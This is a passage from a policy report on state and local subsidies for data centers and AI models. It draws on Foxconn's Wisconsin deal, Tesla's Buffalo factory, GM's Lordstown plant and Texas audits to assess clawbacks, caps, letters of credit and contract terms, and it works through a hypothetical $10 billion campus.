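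*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models an AI developer, a business that adapts the developer's model for users, and a rival developer who arrives later. Without a subsidy, the first developer may charge a low fee so that the business gains experience with its model and won't want to switch. If the government pays part of the fee, the business will use the model more, which makes a high fee more tempting. The developer can then raise its fee by more than the subsidy. For example, if a $2 subsidy on a $10 fee led the developer to charge $13, the business would pay $11 instead of $10. In these conditions, the developer also shares less technical information, which makes the model harder to adapt, and welfare falls even before counting the public money.

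Xu and colleagues also find conditions in which a small subsidy benefits the two developers, the business and its customers. Qian and colleagues, who model two competing businesses that buy from one developer, find that compute subsidies help consumers only when computing and data preparation are fairly cheap. A program that fails today might therefore work later, as computing costs fall.

Neither paper tests its predictions on an actual program, and both concern payments for using AI models, not for building data centers. But they suggest a useful check, which is to compare what users pay before and after the subsidy. India limits the problem by setting computing prices through competitive bidding, so a supplier can't simply raise its prices when the subsidy begins.

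A construction subsidy benefits users only if it adds capacity and the extra capacity lowers prices. Where the electricity supply limits how much companies can build, a cheap public loan may raise the owner's profit without lowering the price of computing.

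## What happened when subsidized companies missed their promises

When a subsidized company hires fewer people than it promised or leaves early, the public's loss depends largely on how much the government has already given it. Foxconn's project in Wisconsin is a useful test because the state gave tax credits only for results, while local governments spent heavily before Foxconn had delivered any. Microsoft has since built a data center on part of the site.

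### Foxconn's contract with the state

In 2017, Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, promised to invest $10 billion in an LCD screen factory in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and employ 13,000 people. The state offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits over 15 years. The full public cost could approach $4.5 billion, according to FOX6's *New Legislative Fiscal Bureau analysis shows cost to taxpayers for Foxconn* (2018). That total included $764 million in local incentives, $408 million to expand Interstate 94 and $134 million for other roads. According to WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, state analysts calculated that the state would not break even until 2043, even counting another 22,000 jobs they expected the factory to support elsewhere.

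Foxconn could collect the credits only after it had hired and invested. It missed its first hiring target, with 178 jobs at the end of 2018 instead of the required 260, so it received none of the $9.5 million available for that year, according to Moody's *Foxconn's missed job creation target is credit negative for Mount Pleasant* (2019). A year later, it still had fewer than 300 full-time workers in the state. The Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation (WEDC), which administered the credits, paid nothing under the original contract, according to Cushman's *How Much Smaller is the New Contract Between Wisconsin and Foxconn?* (2021).

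The state and Foxconn then rewrote the contract in 2021, and they amended it again in 2025.

| Contract | Maximum state credits | Jobs | Investment | Maximum credits per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.85 billion | 13,000 | $10 billion | $219,000 |
| 2021 | $80 million | 1,454 | $672 million | $55,000 |
| 2025 | $96 million | 2,616 | $1.2 billion | $37,000 |

Governor Tony Evers said the 2021 contract saved taxpayers $2.77 billion, but Foxconn was never likely to earn most of that money. Robin Vos, the Republican speaker of the state Assembly, objected that the new deal gave the company more than the old one. He had a point, because the state had been paying nothing, and it began to pay after cutting the job target by almost 90 percent. In return, the state got a much lower cap on credits and a stronger clawback. The 2021 contract lets it recover all of its credits after a default,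 while the original allowed it to recover varying amounts, according to FOX6's *Details of new Foxconn, Wisconsin tax credit and jobs deal*. The state also could not have used the original clawback before 2023.

Foxconn has mostly met the smaller targets. It first qualified for credits in December 2021, when it received $2.2 million for creating 579 jobs and $26.6 million for investing $266 million through 2020. To receive anything for 2021, it needed at least 747 jobs at the end of that year. WEDC counted 768 and awarded the full $8.6 million. The state's Legislative Audit Bureau found that WEDC had followed the rules in checking the claim. By the end of 2024, Foxconn had created 1,242 jobs and qualified for $62.9 million, according to WEDC (2025), or about $51,000 per job.

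Foxconn now makes AI servers in Mount Pleasant and expects to add about 700 jobs by mid-2027, according to *Foxconn Claims It Will Add 700 Jobs in Wisconsin* (Schulz, 2026).

### The local governments' larger risk

Under a separate agreement with Foxconn, Mount Pleasant and Racine County borrowed money to buy land and build roads, water mains and sewers. In early 2019, short-term notes for the project made up more than 70 percent of the county's outstanding debt. Moody's lowered both governments' credit ratings that year. The 2021 renegotiation changed only the state's contract, so it did not help them.

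Published figures for the local debt and spending differ widely. Fortune (2022) reported that the two governments had borrowed nearly $1 billion. Urban Milwaukee's 2021 column *The True Costs of New Foxconn Deal* put their spending to date at $256 million of the $808 million committed. Fortune's figure may count both the short-term notes and the bonds that replaced them.

The local agreement did not depend on jobs, but it had several layers of financial protection, which Racine County describes:

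- Foxconn put in $60 million in cash at the start.
- It pays a special assessment of about $7.3 million a year through 2039 to cover the county's land costs.
- From 2023 through 2047, it must pay property tax as if its campus were worth at least $1.4 billion, whatever it has built.
- The village and county hold a mortgage on Foxconn's land, and a Foxconn affiliate guaranteed part of their initial debt.

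In January 2022, a year before the $1.4 billion guarantee took effect, Foxconn had added only about $528 million of taxable value. Residents feared that it would abandon the project and leave them with the debt, but it paid the village $14.3 million for 2023 and $15 million for 2024 to make up for the shortfall, on top of its ordinary taxes (Conquest-Ware, 2026, *Foxconn Paid Mount Pleasant $15 Million Make-Up Fee in 2025*).

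The conditions on the credits kept the state from paying for jobs that never came, but they could not recover the $168 million it had spent on roads by 2021. The local governments' early spending was a much larger risk for their size. Foxconn has covered it so far because the company was solvent and had promised a fixed minimum payment that did not depend on the factory's success.

Other losses fell outside both contracts. Mount Pleasant sought about 130 parcels for the project's roads and utilities, paying 140 percent of the appraised value for homes. WPR found that in some cases the road plans changed before crews demolished the houses. The village had also promised to cover any shortfall in water sales, and the bill for 2021 was $3.5 million, according to A Better Mount Pleasant (2022), a local campaign group. Electricity customers across the state would pay another $257 million, including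 interest, for power lines and a substation, according to Urban Milwaukee's column.

The column's estimate that taxpayers spent $523,000 per job is too high as a final figure because it includes $256 million of local spending that Foxconn's payments are meant to cover. Without that spending, the figure is about $347,000 per job. Other drivers and electricity customers also get some use from the roads and power lines.

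### Microsoft's use of the site

In March 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay about $50 million for 315 acres that the village had reserved for Foxconn. According to the Wisconsin Technology Council, the money left after the village's costs went to Foxconn as partial repayment of the $60 million it had advanced. Later that year, Microsoft agreed to buy more than 1,000 additional acres for $100 million. Microsoft guaranteed $1.4 billion of taxable value by 2028, in addition to Foxconn's guarantee, and gave the village the right to buy back land if Microsoft built fewer than four buildings.

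WPR's *Mount Pleasant deal with Microsoft will include no public financial incentives* reports that the village might now pay off the debt 7 to 14 years early. The headline is true only in that the second purchase came with no additional local incentives. Another agreement from 2023 entitled Microsoft to as much as $5 million a year from the village, and Wisconsin also exempts data centers from sales tax. Microsoft gave up the $5 million in September 2026, and nearly all of it will go back to the village, according to *Microsoft Foregoes Data Center Incentive*, a Mount Pleasant press release published by Urban Milwaukee. The village also says the first data center is finished and more than 550 people work on the campus.

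This is much better than an empty field, and the early public works probably helped by creating a large site with water and power. But nobody approving the Foxconn deal in 2017 could have counted on an AI boom to fill the land, and a county can't count on another boom to refill a failed data center.

Foxconn's original credits also depended on hiring more than most data center exemptions do. A company that buys tax-free servers usually keeps the benefit even if it hires few people, and many states set no job requirement. The local spending on land, roads and power lines for Foxconn is a closer parallel, because a county may also have to pay for these before a data center opens.

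### The solar factory in Buffalo and the car plant in Lordstown

New York State took more of the risk in Buffalo. It spent about $950 million to build and equip a solar panel factory for SolarCity, which Tesla bought in 2016, and leased it to the company for $1 a year. The company promised 1,460 jobs in Buffalo and $5 billion of spending in the state over ten years. It would owe about $41 million for each year it missed its targets.

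Tesla's solar business grew far less than planned, and its partner Panasonic left the Buffalo factory in 2020. New York postponed the job deadline during the pandemic, and Tesla then reported meeting it. Many of Tesla's Buffalo employees label images for driver-assistance software instead of making solar panels. The company could therefore meet the job requirement without creating the industry the state had paid for.

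The penalty was also small compared with the public spending. The penalty for one missed year would have returned about 4 percent of the state's money, and penalties for ten missed years would have returned about 43 percent. The state still owns the building, though, and other companies could use it.

A private data center owner normally pays for its own building and servers, so most tax breaks don't put this much public money at risk up front. The Buffalo deal is more like a government buying an AI supercomputer or building a power plant for one customer. The deal also shows how job counts can mislead, since a data center company could meet a target by moving existing office staff to the site.

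General Motors kept its commitments at Lordstown, Ohio, for years before closing its car factory there in March 2019. It had received about $60 million in state tax credits on condition that it keep the factory running and maintain thousands of jobs well beyond that year. Ohio had the right to demand all the money back, and the state attorney general urged it to do so. In September 2020, the board that oversees the credits settled for $28 million in cash and $12 million of spending on local projects such as job training.

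GM, one of the country's largest companies, could easily have paid the full amount, but officials took into account the battery factory it was building nearby with the Korean company LG Chem. Their leniency may have been sensible if they valued the new jobs and future cooperation. Still, the state recovered less than half of its credits in cash.

| Support | What the government gave before the promised results | What it recovered |
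|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin's credits for Foxconn | Nothing | Nothing to recover, since the credits followed verified hiring and investment |
| Local land and public works for Foxconn | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Continuing payments from Foxconn, plus tax revenue from Microsoft |
| Buffalo factory | About $950 million | The building, which the state still owns |
| Ohio's credits for GM | Credits for a factory that was supposed to stay open longer | $28 million in cash and $12 million for local projects, out of about $60 million |

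Pay-for-performance protects the government from a project that never starts, because the government pays only after the company hires, but it doesn't protect against a project that closes early, as GM's Lordstown plant did. A data center with a 20-year exemption presents the same risk, because the company can leave after the state has waived tax on one or two sets of servers. The state may also find it harder to recover money from the data center's owner than from GM if the owner is a special-purpose company with no other assets.

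### Stadiums can meet their contracts and still disappoint

There is much more research on sports stadiums. State and local governments in the United States and Canada spent about $33 billion on major-league venues between 1970 and 2020. In 2023, the economists John Charles Bradbury, Dennis Coates and Brad Humphreys reviewed three decades of studies and concluded that teams and stadiums have very limited effects on local economies, and that the benefits usually fall well short of the public cost, even counting civic pride.

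The main reason is that local fans have limited money for entertainment. If a family spends $200 at a game instead of at restaurants and cinemas in the same city, the city gains little. Much of the money goes to players and owners who may live elsewhere.

Data centers don't have the same substitution problem as stadiums, because most of their customers are outside the area and residents don't spend less at local restaurants when one opens. They can also pay substantial property tax, whereas many stadiums are government-owned and pay none. In both cases, much of the money leaves the area, going to athletes or chip manufacturers, and cities and states bid against one another for the projects.

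A clawback is little use if the team builds the stadium and plays every game it promised but the forecast growth never appears. The contract doesn't require that growth, so the city has nothing to enforce. The same is true of a data center that opens on time with the promised staff but never attracts the suppliers its supporters predicted.

### The Upjohn Institute's study of 50 projects

Individual failures can make subsidies look worse than they are, because successful projects get less attention. Bartik and his colleagues at the Upjohn Institute made a broader comparison in a June 2026 study of clean energy projects, including battery plants, hydrogen facilities, and wind and solar farms. They started with the 100 largest recent investments and kept the 50 for which they could find good information about state and local incentives. These projects promised about 95,000 jobs and were offered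 about $29 billion.

For the median project, state residents gained $1.47 of income for every dollar of incentives. Benefits exceeded costs for 35 projects, but the other 15, or 30 percent, did not recover the cost of their incentives. Thirteen projects had a benefit-cost ratio above 3, and Bartik reports that seven had a ratio below 0.5.

These ratios are 20-year forecasts from an economic model, based on each project's status in late 2025. Most of the benefits come from new jobs that raise residents' earnings. The model leaves out environmental effects and any change in energy costs.

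The results also depend on a high but-for share, with a median of 78 percent. Bartik's earlier review found only 2 to 25 percent for typical incentives, but these packages are much larger, with a median of about $385,000 per job, and the model assumes that larger incentives change more decisions. If benefits are proportional to the share, a project with the median ratio and share would break even if its share fell to about 53 percent. Anyone who doubts that subsidies caused three-quarters of these investments therefore also has reason to doubt that the typical project pays off.

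Cancellations could lower the returns. E2, a business group that supports clean energy, counted $34.8 billion of canceled or downsized clean energy investment in 2025, against $12.3 billion of new announcements. Electric vehicle and battery projects, which had the best results in the Upjohn study (a median ratio of 2.34), accounted for most of the reversals. Any of these projects that companies canceled after late 2025 would still appear in the study as active.

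A cancellation costs the government little if it hasn't paid anything. If it has already given a grant or built a road, its loss depends on how much it can recover. Upjohn Institute's *New study* (2026) reports that governments can significantly reduce their losses on canceled projects if they cut future incentives and also recover much of what they paid upfront. This finding appears to come from the study's model, not from data on what governments have recovered.

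The size of the incentive matters even when the project goes ahead. At the median subsidy of about $33,000 per job-year, benefits are typically around twice the costs, according to the Upjohn Institute's *When do public subsidies for clean energy projects pay off* (2026). Above about $100,000 per job-year, costs tend to exceed benefits. A large package is more likely to win the project, but residents pay for it through higher taxes or fewer services, which reduces employment elsewhere in the state.

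The ratio is about 50 percent higher in distressed areas, because more of the jobs go to residents who would otherwise be out of work. It is about 30 percent lower where new housing is tightly limited, because growth pushes up living costs. Customized services such as job training are about 50 percent more effective per dollar than cash.

### Why data centers would do worse on this test

Data centers provide few permanent jobs for the size of their subsidies. The hypothetical $2 billion project from earlier sections receives a package worth $327 million and creates 150 permanent jobs, or about $2.2 million per job, nearly six times the Upjohn median. Over 20 years, that is $109,000 per job-year, slightly above the level at which costs tend to exceed benefits. Including the 2,000 job-years of construction work lowers the figure to about $65,000, but the study's comparison seems to use permanent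 jobs.

Virginia's actual figures are higher. Its exemption cost the state about $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, when the operators using it employed 9,395 people. That is about $170,000 per job for that one year. Counting contractors who work full time at the sites would lower the figure somewhat.

The study's closest comparison to data centers is probably the group that includes wind farms, solar farms and clean fuel plants, which also tend to have high incentives and few direct jobs. The group's median ratio was 0.83, a loss of 17 cents for each dollar of incentives. A data center with even fewer jobs per dollar could do worse.

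A particular data center deal could still be worthwhile, because the main local benefit is usually property tax, while the Upjohn thresholds come from projects whose main benefit is earnings. A county that collects a lot of tax on the building and servers could gain even at $170,000 per job-year. But supporters can't cite the study's favorable average to support data center subsidies, and have to show that the additional tax revenue covers the cost at a realistic but-for share.

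### Evidence on how often clawbacks work

There is no national record of how often American governments write, trigger, waive or collect on clawbacks. In 2012, Good Jobs First examined 238 state subsidy programs and found that most had some way to penalize a company that missed its commitments, though many agencies did not independently check what companies reported. That survey is now old, and it covered the programs' rules rather than how often penalties were imposed. Government accounting standards require governments to describe the terms for recovering abated taxes, but not to report how much they recover each year.

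The evidence on collection therefore consists mostly of cases, and the well-known ones are a poor sample because reporters are more likely to write about a disputed $60 million repayment than about a small company that quietly returns a grant. Lordstown shows that a government may accept much less than it is owed, but not how often that happens.

It is also unclear whether clawbacks deter companies from breaking their promises. GM closed Lordstown despite the risk of repaying $60 million, which was presumably small compared with the cost of running a factory it no longer wanted. Tesla had a stronger reason to keep its headcount up in Buffalo, since a $41 million penalty equals about $28,000 a year for each required job. Foxconn cleared its 2021 threshold by only 21 jobs. It may have hired just enough people to qualify, but a single result could easily be a coincidence.

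A clawback may also discourage weak companies from applying. The cases provide no evidence on this, because they include only companies that accepted the terms.

The share of waived taxes that governments recover can decide whether a deal pays off. In the earlier demand test, the company leaves the $2 billion data center at the end of year seven, after governments have waived $204 million in taxes. At a but-for share of 60 percent, they lose $22 million. Recovering a quarter of the waived taxes, in present value, would turn that loss into a gain of about $29 million. Without a reliable collection rate, an evaluator should assume in the main estimate that the government recovers nothing beyond any cash or bank guarantee it already holds, and show larger recoveries separately.

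## Writing and enforcing safeguards and clawback terms

A government's chance of getting its money back depends mostly on what it wrote into the agreement before construction began. The table lists eleven terms in drafting order. "Tested" means governments have used the term and the results are known. "Inferred" means past deals went wrong in a way the term would have limited, and "plausible" means only reasoning supports it. Nobody seems to have compared similar deals with and without these terms, so even a "tested" rating is only modest evidence that a term works.

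| Term | Failure it answers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar cap | The tax break grows with the project | Inferred |
| Expiry date | New phases and new servers extend the break for decades | Inferred |
| Verified milestones | The company uses the break before anyone checks its promises | Tested |
| Payment after performance | The government pays and the project never arrives | Tested |
| Measurable trigger | The site stands half empty but breaks no rule | Inferred |
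| Repayment schedule with interest | The company leaves early and keeps what it received | Tested, with mixed results |
| Parent guarantee or letter of credit | The company that owes the money has none | Tested, mostly outside data centers |
| Rules on sale of the site | The seller escapes its promises and the buyer never made any | Plausible |
| Disclosure | Nobody can compare the cost with the results | Inferred |
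| Audit rights | The company's own reports are wrong | Tested |
| Removal of abandoned works | The county inherits a derelict site | Plausible |

### Limiting the size and length of the subsidy

In Saline Township, Michigan, a tax break grew about ninefold because a settlement set a percentage but apparently no dollar limit. The Related Companies, a developer, is building a data center there for Oracle and its customer OpenAI. Related sued the township, and the court order that settled the case required officials to grant a 50 percent property tax abatement for 12 years. The project's value rose from $4.8 billion at the time of the order to $43 billion by July 2026.

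On July 14, the township board approved the tax break for only the original $4.8 billion. That would have cut the break's value from $147 million a year to less than $20 million, according to *Massive data center wins local tax break* (Gardner, 2026). Three days later, the board reversed itself and accepted the $43 billion figure (Meerschaert, 2026, *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle*). A resident and her attorney then asked the State Tax Commission to step in (Michigan Advance, 2026, *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break, an attorney argues*).

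If the yearly amounts held steady, the difference over 12 years would be more than $1.5 billion. A short cap clause in the settlement, such as "50 percent of the tax for 12 years, up to a total of $240 million," could have avoided the dispute. Under a cap, the company can still expand, but it has to ask again before the public subsidizes the expansion.

The cap should apply to the full tax break, with no deduction for what the company gives back. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, expects to rebate about $529 million of property tax over 20 years, while the developer will pay $18 million into a community fund. Residents may hear more about the fund than the rebate, but the fund returns only about 3 cents of each dollar rebated.

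The Cedar Rapids figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, which compares ten contracts between local governments and data center developers. The federation, a science policy group, calls them community benefits agreements because each promises the host community something, such as money, road works or limits on noise. The earlier *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* describes the federation's search for the first eight, some of which it could get only through public records requests.

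An expiry date needs to cover every phase of the project, so a single final date for the whole site would be safer than separate periods for each phase. Texas limits property tax abatements to ten years, but El Paso's package of tax breaks for Meta runs for 35 years because each phase has its own period. Marysville, Ohio, exempts each new building for 15 years and grants no new exemptions after 2045, so a building that qualifies in the last year could stay exempt until about 2060.

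The federation recommends that no government promise incentives for more than five years without a chance to renegotiate. That limit would suit the server refresh cycle, but a company choosing a site wants to know what its replacement servers will cost. A reasonable compromise is to fix the terms for the original project, up to the cap, and renegotiate only for later phases and spending above the cap.

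### Paying after verified results

Texas grants data centers a sales tax exemption before checking that they have met its terms. A company that promises to invest and hire receives a certificate and can start buying equipment tax-free at once, then has five years to keep its promises. By July 2026, the state had certified 138 data centers and audited 20, and six of those audited had broken the terms, according to The Texas Tribune's *Audits lag for Texas data centers getting sales tax break* (2026). At least four had created too few jobs, one had built too little floor space and one reported that its required power agreement had fallen through.

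A failure rate of 30 percent is high, but the 20 sites are a small, early sample. Most of the other sites had not reached their fifth year, so the audits are weak evidence about the AI campuses that companies are building now. Gainey also reports that some of the 20 audits were still under way. The audit workload will grow, since officials expect to certify about ten more data centers a month, which would mean about 120 five-year audits a year in the early 2030s.

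The safer order is for the company to pay the tax and claim a refund once an official has verified the result. Wisconsin's original contract with Foxconn worked this way, which is why the state owed nothing when the jobs didn't appear. The milestones should follow the order of the project:

1. The company shows a signed power contract and a final design.
2. It finishes the first building and the utility connects it.
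3. It installs the promised equipment.
4. It operates the site for a full year, and then for each later year.

Under the first milestone, the Texas site without a power agreement would have received nothing. The same order can apply to public works. In El Paso, Meta pays for work on a nearby road first, and the city then reimburses part of the cost, up to $7.5 million. If Meta had dropped the project before starting the road, the city would not have paid for an unneeded road.

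### Why job targets are weak triggers

A trigger is the event that reduces a subsidy or makes the company repay it. Most governments that set one base it on jobs. Cobler and Keemahill (2026), in *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, reviewed 53 local tax agreements covering 34 data centers. Together the agreements guaranteed 465 jobs, or about 14 per data center, and roughly half had no job terms. The companies say they expect to create many hundreds more jobs, but the agreements don't require them to.

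El Paso's deal accounts for more than half of the $1 billion. Planetizen's *Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in taxes to data centers* (2026), a reprint of the review, reports that the city and county agreed to forgive 80 percent of Meta's property tax, then worth a projected $550 million. Meta must maintain 50 jobs and an investment of $800 million. The project has since grown from $1.5 billion to more than $10 billion, but the job target has not changed, and the required investment is less than a tenth of what Meta now plans to spend.

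If each of those 50 workers earns $100,000, their wages come to $5 million a year, while the tax break averages about $16 million a year even by the original estimate. Meta could hire 50 people it didn't need and still save far more in taxes than it spent on their wages. A job target is also a poor test for the most important failures, because a half-empty data center still needs guards and technicians.

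Gardner (2026) points out in *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask* that local tax abatements were designed for manufacturers that create many jobs. A data center's main local benefit is tax revenue. Cobler (2026), in *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue*, covers a study projecting that the industry will pay Texas local governments $5.1 billion a year by 2028. A contract should therefore protect that revenue directly.

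| Measure | Who already records it | What it catches | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxable value | County assessor | Empty buildings, servers that the owner never replaces | Falls as servers age, and the owner can appeal |
| Energized capacity (megawatts the utility can deliver) | Utility | A building without power | The site may have power but few servers |
| Years in operation | Utility, from the meter | An early exit | Needs a minimum level of use, or one running server would count |

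These measures work best together. A contract could require 300 megawatts of energized capacity by the end of year three and average use of at least half that amount in every later year. It could also set a minimum yearly tax payment, which would avoid arguments about the assessor's valuation. Foxconn's payments to Mount Pleasant are the best precedent for the minimum payment. The capacity and use requirements are inferences from how data centers fail, since no one has enforced either over the life of a site.

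St. Louis has proposed something close to this. Its developer would pay damages if yearly tax revenue fell below projections or if it hired too few people, though the terms may still be under negotiation. The federation's descriptions of its ten agreements suggest that some have binding job requirements, although it concludes that none do. El Paso can reduce Meta's rebates if the company misses its job targets, and the developer in Warrenton, Missouri, owes extra payments if it creates fewer than 35 jobs in each of two phases.

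Promises about noise or water need numbers, just as promises about money do. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, has a 20-year agreement that limits its data centers to 20,000 gallons of water a day, which anyone can check with a meter. Noise must not exceed the existing background level at nearby homes and parks, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. But the federation found no decibel figure in the agreement, and the city can complain only once every two years. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* criticizes the agreement for often using flexible or ambiguous wording where it needed measurable standards.

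### Repayment that a government can collect

Texas's written clawback terms are among the toughest. A data center that misses a requirement loses its certificate and owes all the state tax it avoided, plus penalties and interest from the date of each purchase, according to the Texas Comptroller's *State Sales Tax Exemption for Qualifying Data Centers*. Gainey reported that one company that gave up its certificate has had to repay nearly $5.6 million.

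The rule may be too harsh to enforce on a large site. If a company bought $7 billion of equipment tax-free and created 38 jobs instead of the required 40, it would owe about $438 million before penalties. Officials would face great pressure to find a way around the rule, as Ohio did with General Motors. The rule is also weak in later years. A large data center certified in 2026 has until 2031 to create its 40 jobs and must keep each for five years. It could then cut all of them by 2036 without breaking the rule, even though its exemption would run until 2046.

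A sliding schedule, in which the company repays 10 percent for a 10 percent shortfall, is easier to defend. If the data center stops operating for more than a year, Marysville can recover up to all of the property tax it exempted in the year of closure and the two years before. The city can't recover the tax from earlier years, but the company was operating then.

The contract should also state what the company owes, as a dollar amount or a formula. Several of the ten agreements bar claims for indirect losses, which could include growth or tax revenue that never came. American courts may refuse to enforce an agreed sum that looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. Tying the sum to waived taxes and unused public works should reduce that risk. A short cure period, such as the 60 days in Cedar Rapids, gives the company time to correct an honest mistake.

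The company that signs may own nothing except the site, so the government needs security from someone else. There are three common forms:

- **Parent guarantee.** The parent company promises to pay, possibly only up to a limit, as with Toshiba's guarantee for the V.C. Summer reactors.
- **Letter of credit.** A bank promises to pay on demand, which protects the government even if the company and its parent both fail. Lancaster has one behind its developers' $20 million of contributions.
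- **Lien.** The government can claim money from the sale of the property, as in Marysville. A lien may be worth little if lenders rank ahead of it and the site sells for less than their loans.

A letter of credit is the best choice for a large sum. Banks often issue these letters for a year at a time, so the contract should let the government draw the full amount if the company fails to renew. The money must also be separate from any security the utility holds for its exit fee, because the company would probably owe the clawback and the exit fee at the same time.

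Security also makes a clawback easier to enforce. If the contract requires the treasurer to draw on the letter of credit once an outside auditor certifies a breach, the breach becomes harder for officials to ignore. A further rule could require a public vote to waive any repayment. Both ideas are plausible but untested for data centers.

### Sales of the site, public records and closure

Owners sell data centers and move them between subsidiaries, so the contract should specify who remains responsible after a transfer. In El Paso, Meta can transfer its rights and obligations to affiliates and future owners just by giving notice. Marysville's contract also releases the original company once it gives notice. A financially weak company could therefore end up owing the money under a contract that a strong one signed.

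Frederick County, Maryland, has better terms. A transfer needs the county's written approval, which it can't unreasonably withhold, and the obligations bind every later owner. Lenders with a power of sale must also agree to rank behind the county. A model agreement from the NAACP also requires consent to any transfer and stays in force until the site is decommissioned. The simplest rule is to keep the seller liable until the buyer provides equal security.

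Disclosure has to begin before the vote. Meta negotiated in El Paso as Wurldwide, LLC, and in Fort Worth as Winner, LLC. El Paso's leaders signed nondisclosure agreements that kept the talks off public agendas. Hundreds of residents didn't know enough to object until years after the city had signed the deal, and in June the council met to consider backing out. Many Texas local governments also left out financial details that the state requires them to report, such as the value of the deal.

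A useful clause would identify the parent company and require the full agreement to be published at least 30 days before the vote, along with the estimated cost to each government. It would also require the company to report its taxes, capacity and jobs every year afterward. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, went further by requiring their own approval before the city offers a data center developer any tax incentive. The size of a tax break should be public, though some technical details may deserve secrecy. The agreement in DeKalb, Illinois, gives the company too much control by letting it review and redact documents about itself before the city releases them on request.

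An auditor also needs information that the company didn't produce. El Paso may inspect Meta's site once a year, with a company escort. The assessor's records, the utility's meter readings and the state's payroll data would be more useful, and the contract should let the auditor see all of them. The company could pay a yearly fee for the audits, so that they don't depend on the next budget.

The last term covers what happens if the site closes. Local officials interviewed by the federation did not know of any data center that had shut down or been formally decommissioned, so nobody has tested these clauses. One official advised approving the closure plan at the same time as the data center. The contract can require the owner to remove fuel, batteries and generators and make the buildings safe after a year or two without a tenant. A deposit that rises as the site ages would keep the cost low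 in the early years, when a buyer is more likely. The government should have the option to leave the substation and power lines in place, since they may attract the next tenant.

### One campus under three contracts

A $10 billion campus, five times the size of the earlier hypothetical data center, shows how much these terms are worth. The calculation makes the following assumptions:

- The company spends $5 billion on servers and network gear, $2 billion on power and cooling equipment, and $3 billion on land and buildings. It replaces the servers and network gear in years 5, 10 and 15 at the same price.
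- State and local sales tax on equipment totals 7 percent, which comes to $490 million at the start and $350 million at each refresh.
- The county's property tax break is worth $40 million a year for ten years. The company pays another $110 million a year in other taxes for 20 years.
- Governments spend $100 million at the start on a road, a water main and a land discount.
- As in the demand test, half use halves every tax and tax break, and an exit at the end of year seven leaves the site empty.
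- The but-for share is 60 percent under all three contracts. The discount rate and the interest on repayments are both 4 percent.
- The governments collect everything the third contract entitles them to. The calculation leaves out wages, public services, grid costs and loans.

Under the unconditional contract, governments waive the taxes as they fall due and can't recover anything.

Under pay-for-performance, the company pays every tax on time. At the end of each year of operation, it gets back the amount of that year's property tax break and a fifth of the sales tax on its latest equipment purchase.

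The third contract adds secured repayment. If the company closes the site, it returns its last three years of property tax refunds, the same period as in Marysville. It also repays one-twentieth of the cost of the public works and land discount for each year left in the 20-year period. If half the campus is unused at the end of year five, the company repays half of that cost. A $225 million letter of credit covers the most the company could owe.

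The first table gives the present value of the tax due under ordinary rules and of the public support, in millions of dollars. Support includes the $100 million spent at the start, minus any repayments.

| Scenario | Tax due under ordinary rules | Support: unconditional | Support: pay-for-performance | Support: with secured repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full use for 20 years | 3,033 | 1,633 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
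| Half use for 20 years | 1,516 | 866 | 800 | 750 |
| Exit at the end of year seven | 1,680 | 1,118 | 885 | 725 |

The public's gain is 60 percent of the tax due, minus the support. With full use and no conditions, for example, the tax share is $1,820 million and the support is $1,633 million, so the gain is $187 million. The earlier formula gives the same answer. The averages use the probabilities from the demand test.

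| Scenario | Probability | Unconditional | Pay-for-performance | With secured repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full use for 20 years | 50% | +187 | +319 | +319 |
| Half use for 20 years | 30% | +43 | +110 | +160 |
| Exit at the end of year seven | 20% | −110 | +123 | +283 |
| Weighted average | | +85 | +217 | +264 |

The contract matters most when the company leaves early. Under pay-for-performance, governments keep three-fifths of the sales tax on the second set of servers, because the company has operated them for only two of their five years. Secured repayment then brings in about $210 million in cash, worth $160 million in present value. If the company had no money and governments had no letter of credit, the result would fall back to $123 million.

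With full use, governments gain $133 million from pay-for-performance only because they hold the money for longer. If the company requires a 10 percent return, the delay makes the tax break worth about $224 million less to it, a larger loss than the governments' gain.

Better terms can't make a subsidy worthwhile if it changes few decisions. On average, they improve the public's result by $133 million or $180 million, depending on the terms, and the gain is the same at any but-for share. At a share of 30 percent, the unconditional contract loses $608 million and the strictest still loses $428 million. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Limit Corporate Tax Exemptions* argues that states should disqualify data centers from these tax breaks altogether. When the share is that low, refusing the subsidy is better than writing a careful contract for it.

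### Whether strict terms drive projects away

A company with several good sites may choose the one with the easiest terms. This is a serious objection to strict terms because losing a worthwhile project can cost the public more than any clause saves. In the campus example, the public would do better with the unconditional contract if the strictest one raised the chance of losing the project by more than about 15 percentage points.

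The real risk may be smaller, because the $224 million that the delay costs the company is only about 2 percent of its initial spending and is unlikely to outweigh getting power a year sooner. A dollar cap, an audit or a duty to repay costs a company very little if it expects to do what it promised, so officials should ask a company that resists those terms what it expects to go wrong.

Local governments may also have more bargaining power than they realize. *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers* (Gerber, 2026) reports that Randy Figg, a councilman in St. Joseph County, Indiana, regrets voting in 2024 for tax breaks for Amazon's campus there. Officials had indicated that Amazon wouldn't build there without the breaks, but he now doubts that. They cost the county $38 million in the first half of 2026. His doubts don't prove that Amazon would have come anyway, but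 it now has fewer alternatives in Indiana, where 36 of the 92 counties have moratoriums or bans on data centers. A county that still welcomes them can therefore ask for more.

A government that has to concede something could reasonably start with the timing of refunds, because delaying them costs the company more than it benefits the public. The government could waive the tax immediately and ask for a larger letter of credit, which would keep most of the public's protection if the company leaves early. It should keep the dollar cap, because without one it doesn't know how much it has agreed to give up.

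### When a company declines the subsidy

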